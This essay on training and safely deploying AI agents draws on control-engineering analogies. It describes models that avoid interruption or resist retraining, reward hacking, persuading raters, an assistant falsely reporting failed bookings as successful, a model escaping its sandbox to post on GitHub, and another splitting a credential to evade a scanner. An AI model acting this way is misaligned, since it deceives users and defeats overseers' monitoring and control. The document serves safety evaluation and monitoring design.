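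Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement gains one point with each of them and loses one with anyone else. Encouraging everybody changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. Encouraging only the vulnerable users changes it by +0.02, so if the model can tell the two groups apart, training on the ratings won't discourage it from treating them differently. This 2% of users is enough to corrupt the model's goal, even though 2% of levels helped correct the agent's goal in CoinRun.

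The users in this study were language models instructed to react in certain ways, so the study doesn't show how often real users would reward such behavior. Williams and colleagues call the setup for risky choices unrealistic. They argue that the finding about small groups makes the realism of the average user less important, because some real users probably reward harmful answers.

A PID controller can't change how its thermometer measures temperature, but an agent that talks to its raters can get them to score it more generously through ordinary conversation, without access to any system it shouldn't touch.

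### Interrupting and retuning a learner

Solvay's engineers could change the PID settings whenever they liked without the controller doing anything to prevent it, because its output depends only on the reference and the measurements. IFT doesn't create an incentive to avoid updates either, because its criterion measures how the plant behaves during a run with fixed settings, so no controller can improve its score by making a later update less likely.

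A reinforcement learner may be different, because it estimates future rewards, which human intervention can affect. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If we ignore the time the robot takes to go out, these interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it carried boxes in.

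A second example shows how a learner can come to avoid interruption altogether. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by moving back and forth between two places. In the second place, people can force it to take an action that earns nothing. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before:

- Moving without interruptions is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.
- Staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
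- Moving is worth less than 1.75 if people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second place.

If the learner counts interruptions as part of its task, it stays where it is and never again goes anywhere that someone can interrupt it.

Whether it counts them depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move this estimate toward a target:

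$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{next})$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, and γ the weight on later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, even if a person is about to force a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa doesn't, but they fix this by replacing the forced action in its update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

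The proofs for both rules assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible actions. The interruption also has to replace the agent's action. If a person instead carries the robot indoors, the learner treats this as part of its environment. The theory assumes a correct reward, so it doesn't help with an agent that has learned the wrong goal.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily have the same property. This matters because developers train language models with such methods. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later confirmed that common algorithms differ. Some produce agents that ignore such interventions completely, while others produce agents that try, to varying degrees, to avoid interventions that reduce their reward.

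Retuning changes the policy permanently rather than for a few steps, but it raises the same question of whether the change affects what the learner is optimizing. If every training reward arrives before the next update, the rewards give the agent no direct reason to prevent that update. Cursor's five-hour cycle for updating Composer roughly meets this condition.

Goal misgeneralization weakens this reassurance. An agent trained on short tasks could learn a goal that extends beyond them. If it also understands that developers may change that goal, resisting the change would help it achieve the goal. Jose and Stastny note that increasingly capable models may resist retraining by protecting their goals or deliberately performing below their ability.

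### Can separate checks hold the goal steady?

Developers can supplement the reward with a separate validation test (as in the stopping rule for the throttle valves), written principles for the agent to follow, or human review of its work. Each helps with some of the failures described here.

A validation test works well when it includes a situation where the intended and learned goals lead to different behavior. Moving the coin exposes the CoinRun agent's mistake immediately, but someone has to think of moving it. The standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity that Williams and colleagues used often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

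An average will hide a fault like this. In a test with 500 typical conversations, about ten would involve vulnerable users. If the model harmed all ten, the overall rate of harm would be 2%. Measuring the rate separately for vulnerable users would give 100%, but the developers would have to know which users to separate. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversations it was trained on, because a general test may not contain the clues that trigger the behavior.

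They also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even at up to 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though the model did better on the standard tests. Anthropic had a related problem with the models that broke into outside systems. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for it.

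Jose and Stastny tested written principles by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents before the training that taught it to cheat. The documents presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, expressing it when asked, applying it to related questions and defending it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs for the other models.

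Much the same message had worked as an inoculation prompt, so its content wasn't the problem. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents couldn't overcome the association between cheating and bad behavior that the model had already learned. Documents did influence later learning when they linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning, a connection the model hadn't made before. The study shows that asking a model about a principle is a poor test of whether the principle will survive further training. It used one model and far less text than a large company might, so it doesn't rule out that written principles can work.

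A rule in the prompt isn't fully reliable either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models puzzle games with built-in loopholes, and some cheating remained even when the instructions explicitly prohibited it.

A different weakness of human review is that an agent can learn to convince the reviewers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, this side effect was much smaller. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the explanations weren't convincing. On programming tasks, the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was correct.

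Reading a model's reasoning may not help reviewers much. Williams and colleagues let one of their harmful models write private notes before answering. In these notes, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

They also used another language model as a reviewer to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the reviewer was less likely to catch. The training was now partly optimizing for the reviewer's decisions. Developers who use such a reviewer therefore need another check that never affects the training data, preferably one based on verifiable outcomes, such as whether the ticket exists.

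## Running and judging an exploration trial with a deployed agent

A developer can run a trial of a new agent in much the same order as a tuning round on a plant. Suppose a company's agent handles 100,000 customer requests a day for an online shop, looking up orders, paying refunds and sending emails. The company has trained a new version and must decide whether it should replace the old one. A serious failure here means paying a refund to the wrong person or revealing a customer's private data.

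| Step | Main choice | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the baseline and the permitted actions | Narrow or broad permissions | The agent reaches a system nobody had listed |
| 2. Choose a criterion and a separate validation measure | Quick ratings or slower audits | One improves while the other gets worse |
| 3. Limit the update | Small and frequent, or large and rare | Behavior drifts away from a much older version |
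| 4. Test offline | Old recordings or simulated tasks | Live results differ from the prediction |
| 5. Release to a small share of tasks | Size of the share and length of the trial | A serious failure, or a share that isn't typical |
| 6. Set stopping triggers | Automatic stops or human decisions | Outsiders notice the harm first |
| 7. Adopt the update or return to the baseline | Which side has to be proved | A deadline decides instead of the evidence |

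### Decisions before the trial

The baseline is the version that handles requests today, including its instructions, tools and stored memory, since a change to any of these can change what it does. The company can keep the baseline running on 99% of requests while the new version handles the rest, so both deal with the same day's customers. Solvay, by contrast, could run only one controller at a time on its single column, so an abnormal disturbance could make a good update look bad.

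Narrow permissions, such as a $50 cap on refunds, limit the damage the agent can do during the trial. But the trial then shows only how the new version behaves under that cap. If the company raises the cap to $5,000 when it adopts the new version, it will have tested little of what the agent can then do. The safest choice is to keep the cap after the trial.

An agent may not obey a written limit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The benchmark it was working on called for submissions on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. A half-hour test would have missed this. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen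 the technique and used it.

Customer ratings are a convenient criterion because they arrive within minutes, but an agent can earn high ratings by paying refunds it shouldn't. Audits against payment records are slower but harder to game. The company can train the agent on the ratings and use the audits only for validation.

Small updates make it easier to trace a problem to its cause, while large, infrequent ones leave more time to test each version. Limiting how far a new policy can differ from the old one also makes predictions from old recordings far more reliable.

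### What recordings of the old version can show

The company has a large archive of requests that the old version handled, and can use it to estimate how the new version would have done. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), built an adoption rule on this idea. The user chooses a lowest acceptable performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. If the level is the old policy's own performance, the rule adopts a new policy only when data from the old one show that it is no worse. It works as follows:

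1. Divide the recordings into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a candidate policy.
3. Give each task in the test set a weight, which is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions divided by the old policy's:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{new}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

4. Multiply each task's score by its weight and calculate a lower confidence bound on the average.
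5. Adopt the candidate if the bound is above the chosen level. Otherwise keep the old policy.

If the old version pays a refund in 50% of doubtful cases and the new one in 60%, a recorded refund gets a weight of 1.2 and a recorded refusal 0.8. This weighting works well for a single decision.

Long tasks weaken the estimate because the weights multiply. After many steps, most recordings have a weight near zero and a few have enormous ones, so the average depends on those few. A common rule of thumb divides the number of recordings by the average squared weight to get the number that effectively count. The table does this for 100,000 recordings in which every step is a choice between two options that the old version made with equal probability:

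| Steps per task | New version chooses 60 to 40 | New version chooses 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67,600 | 99,600 |
| 50 | 14,100 | 98,000 |
| 200 | **39** | 92,300 |

For a 200-step task, the larger change reduces the company's recordings to the equivalent of 39, while the smaller change barely reduces them. Trust-region bounds, including the one in *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022), also weaken as tasks get longer.

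One remedy is to adopt only part of the change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a variant that mixes the old and new policies in eleven proportions, from all old to all new, and returns the mixture with the best lower bound. A mixture close to the old policy has less extreme weights, so its bound is tighter, though it also gains less. Testing eleven mixtures on the same data makes it more likely that one will have a high bound by chance, so the company should either correct for this or choose the mixture beforehand.

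The method can't evaluate an action that the old version never took, because the recordings don't contain it. The calculation leaves out whatever follows from that action, so if the score is never negative, the estimate is too low. When the score measures benefits, this is a cautious mistake that makes the new version look worse than it is. But when the score counts harms, the new version looks safer than it is.

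Comparing two performance estimates can also lead to choosing the worse policy. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a rule that switches to a new driving policy when the lower bound on its performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current one. The rule has no margin for error in the second estimate, so if that estimate is too low, the rule can replace the current policy with a slightly worse one.

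The risk also adds up over repeated updates. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit on the risk over k updates from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5%, weekly updates bring this limit to 100% after 20 weeks, at which point the theorem gives no guarantee, though the actual risk may be much lower. Keeping the limit at 5% over a year of weekly updates would require a δ of about 0.1% for each update.

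Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the approach from overall performance to particular harms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user defines the unwanted behavior and its acceptable probability, and the algorithm returns no solution if the data can't support one. The shop could therefore limit wrong refunds separately from its ratings. When the paper came out, Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test its diabetes algorithm on real people. Rare harms are also hard to estimate. If the old version paid three wrong refunds in 100,000 tasks, the estimate for the new version is based on three weighted examples.

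The company can instead let the new version act in simulated tasks. The new version then chooses its own actions, so no weights are needed, and the company can deliberately include dangerous situations. But simulated customers react only as their designers expected. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers such simulations of deployment, as well as fixed tests and adversarial audits.

OpenAI also used replays after the trouble with its long-running model. It paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring, and recreated a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. They missed a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. A company that grades a near miss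 by its actual effect will underestimate the harm the next one could cause. The replays also didn't match the original tasks exactly, so the model didn't always attempt the same action again.

### How many live tasks the trial needs

Next, the company sends a random 1% of requests, or 1,000 a day, to the new version. It wants to show that serious failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), which deals with robot policies, treats each run as a success or a failure and calculates a confidence bound on the success rate. The same approach works here. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence once this probability falls to 5%:

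$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

To rule out serious failures at a rate above 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tasks without one, which takes 30 days at 1,000 tasks a day. If it updates the agent every week and tests each version separately, it gets 7,000 tasks per version and can only rule out rates above about 1 in 2,300. Combining the results of four weekly versions would give their average failure rate, which could be low even if one version were dangerous.

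Bad versions show themselves much sooner than good ones can prove themselves. These are the probabilities of at least one serious failure in the trial:

| True failure rate | First day | First week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 7% | 26% |

The last row shows a drawback of the strict rule. A version ten times safer than required still has a failure in about one trial in four. The company could plan from the start to allow one failure in 47,400 tasks, which gives the same 95% confidence but takes 47 days. It shouldn't start with the 30-day plan and extend it only after a failure, because that second chance would let a version with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

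These calculations assume that the company notices every serious failure. If its checks find only half of them, it needs 60,000 tasks. The calculations also assume that failures are independent, but a fault that appears only during a holiday sale could be absent from the whole trial and then affect hundreds of customers at once.

A larger share of requests would finish the trial sooner. At 10%, the company would reach its 30,000 tasks in three days, having exposed the same number of customers. But a smaller share limits the harm done before people notice a fault. If noticing takes a day and the new version fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks, a 1% share causes about one serious failure in that time and a 10% share about ten. Starting small and then expanding seems better than either. Two days at 1% would have an 86% chance of revealing a version that bad, and three more days at 10% would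 bring the total to 32,000 tasks. However, five days cover fewer kinds of days than a month does.

The company also has to ask whether a limit of 1 serious failure in 10,000 requests is strict enough. After adoption, the new version will handle all 100,000 daily requests, so a rate just below that limit means nearly ten serious failures a day. If the old version causes two a day, a new version that causes nearly five times as many could still pass the trial.

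### When to stop, and how fast

For serious failures, the simplest trigger is to pause at the first one. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause a pause on only 1% of days, so unnecessary pauses are rare. Common problems need a threshold. If 2% of requests normally lead to a complaint, the trial should produce about 20 complaints a day, and a trigger set at 34 in a day would go off by chance about once in 400 days.

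Stopping an agent automatically is fast but interrupts good work, while waiting for a person to decide interrupts less but is slow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a compromise. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Requiring this proof is sensible because a team under deadline pressure can usually think of a harmless explanation. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do.

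Monitoring also needs to cover the whole task. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and a pattern like this may become visible only partway through the task. A company still needs checks on single actions, because they can block a bad action before it happens.

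In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs a model checks whether the model's job still has permission before letting it continue. The software briefly stores recent answers to this check to save work, which causes the delay. If Control Room itself fails, the jobs it controls also lose permission, so their models stop.

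Thirty-five seconds is short for a person, but agents can do a lot in that time. At one action every two seconds, 1,000 agents take 17,500 actions before the halt takes effect:

| Time until the halt | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 17,500 |
| 30 minutes | 900,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 4,500,000 |

The last row corresponds to a real delay. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured name server to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If most of that time went into deciding what to do, a faster stop switch would have helped little.

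The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for shutting down its public services. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop a program the agent has already started on another computer. The shop should therefore use a halt to end a run of bad refunds, and rely on spending caps and delayed payments to limit the damage from refunds issued before the halt takes effect.

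### Adopting the new version or going back

At the end of the trial, the company can adopt the new version unless there is evidence that it is harmful, or keep the old version until there is evidence that the new one is safe. The first rule gets improvements to customers sooner. OpenAI in effect followed it when it released the flattering GPT-4o update because test results were good, even though some experts were uneasy. The second rule holds back some good versions, but it is the better default when a failure could lose a customer's money or expose their private information.

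Switching new requests back to the old version is easy because it is still running. Unfinished tasks need a separate plan. If the new version has promised a refund but not yet paid it, the old version may not have a record of the promise. A person should probably take over any task that already involves money.

Current practice at the large developers relies less on a single count. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company takes its most advanced models from training to release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, there are three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

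- During research, the models run in isolated environments, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
- During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, so its own behavior matters more.
- During external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against users who want to cause harm, and investigates suspicious use afterwards.

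The shop expands its trial by increasing the share of requests it covers, whereas OpenAI expands what the model can reach and who can use it. A company could do both, for instance by trying a new version with its own staff before customers use it.

OpenAI also wants developers to support such decisions with *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Operators in aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be difficult. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold.

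A small company could adopt that last requirement immediately. In its justification, the shop might write that the agent handled 30,000 requests without a serious failure while refunds were capped at $50 and the bank's fraud check was on. The justification would lapse if the shop raised the cap or gave the agent a new tool. Recording these conditions is more useful than recording only that the agent passed, because the people who change the cap a year later may never have heard of the trial.

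OpenAI's framework bases decisions about dangerous capabilities on an overall judgment of the evidence. This judgment can take account of an expert's worry, which a count of failures can't, but it is harder for outsiders to check and easier to relax when a release date is near. The fixed statistical rule in High-confidence policy improvement reduces both problems but leaves out the expert's worry. Companies could sensibly use such a rule for failures they can count, and add a review that can block a release but can't overrule a failed test.

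### Harms that a trial cannot assess

Some failures are too rare for a trial to rule out. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10 million, the shop would need to run 30 million tasks without a failure, which would take 82 years at 1,000 a day. After adoption, at 100,000 tasks a day, a failure that rare would still happen about once every 100 days.

Other harms appear only long after the trial has ended. Suppose the new version gives customers slightly wrong advice about warranties, and they find out when something breaks a year later. With weekly updates, the company will have deployed about 50 other versions by then. If it records which version handled each request, it can at least trace the harm afterwards. Updating less often also helps, but hardly any company will wait a year between updates.

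The third group consists of harms too large to permit even once. The governance framework defines an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If an agent could cause a $1 billion loss, 30,000 safe tasks rule out only a probability of that loss above 1 in 10,000 per task, so the expected loss could still be as high as $100,000 per task. For harms in this group, the developers have to remove the agent's access to whatever could cause them before the trial starts.
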